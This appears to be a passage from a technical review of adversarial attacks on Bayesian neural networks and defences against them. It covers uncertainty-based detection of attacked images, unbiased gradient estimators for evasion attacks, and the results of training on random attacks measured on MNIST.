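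A Bayesian network could also be used to detect and reject attacked images, since its draws may give different predictions for unusual inputs. Feng and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that always rejects clean images first 12.5%.

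Their attack, PGD+, first makes the network misclassify an image and then reduces the network's uncertainty about that image. On MNIST, the three approximate methods scored between 18% and 27%, so they mostly rejected the clean images. HMC scored 60%, slightly better than chance, but only 41% on FashionMNIST. Better inference therefore improved detection, although it had not improved classification.

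*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) generalizes such attacks. In one version, the attacker can choose any average under the predictive distribution, such as a regression model's mean prediction, and search for a small perturbation that moves it towards a target value. The gradient used in this search is a product of two averages over the posterior. Estimating both from the same draws would bias the product, so the attack uses independent draws for each.

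The other version moves the predictive distribution towards a target distribution that the attacker chooses. If the target puts all its probability on one wrong class, the attack maximizes the averaged probability of that class. If the target spreads its probability evenly across the classes, the attack makes the network uncertain about an ordinary image.

The gradient here contains one posterior average divided by another, and a ratio of two sample averages is biased for any finite number of draws. Arce and colleagues remove this bias by writing the exact ratio as an estimate from a few draws plus a series of corrections, each from doubling the number of draws. They compute randomly chosen terms of the series and divide each by its probability of being chosen, which makes the estimate correct on average. The attacker only needs to be able to sample from the posterior and differentiate the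 model, so the method works with both HMC and variational inference.

### Defences that train on random attacks

The defences that have worked best for ordinary networks train on attacked images, and recent work adapts this idea to Bayesian networks. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, describe the attacker by a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ over the altered images $x'$ that might replace an image $x$. During training, they replace the usual likelihood of a label with its average over these attacks,

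$$\int p(y\mid x',\theta)\,p(x'\mid x,\theta)\,dx'.$$

The training objective then contains the logarithm of an average, which is hard to estimate without bias. Jensen's inequality gives a simpler lower bound, the average of the logarithm, and the algorithm maximizes this bound instead.

The paper also proposes a defence that leaves training unchanged. When an image arrives, the defence calculates how likely it is to be an attacked version of each training image, then averages the network's predictions for the training images, weighted by these likelihoods. This requires keeping the whole training set available. One version keeps the posterior fixed, while another also reweights each network drawn from the posterior according to how well it explains the received image.

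The table shows accuracy on MNIST when an attacker can change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2. A robust classifier is possible at this distance because most images are more than 4 away from any image of another class.

| Defence | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| Training on one-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 67% |
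| Training on a mixture of random attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Training against a learned attacker | 96% | 60% |
| Averaging over training images, fixed posterior | 87% | 77% |
| Averaging over training images, updated posterior | 89% | 81% |

Training on random attacks preserved ordinary accuracy and raised adversarial accuracy more than tenfold for the mixture of attacks. The comparison with conventional adversarial training is less convincing than it looks, because that baseline also trained on one-step attacks. Multi-step PGD training, which Mądry and colleagues used for ordinary networks, would be a stronger baseline.

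The figures for the defences that average over training images need particular caution, since an attack can fail against such a defence simply because it does not account for the averaging step. For this reason, Feng and colleagues recommend designing attacks for the whole prediction procedure. These defences also lower ordinary accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points, because averaging over many training images blurs the predictions.
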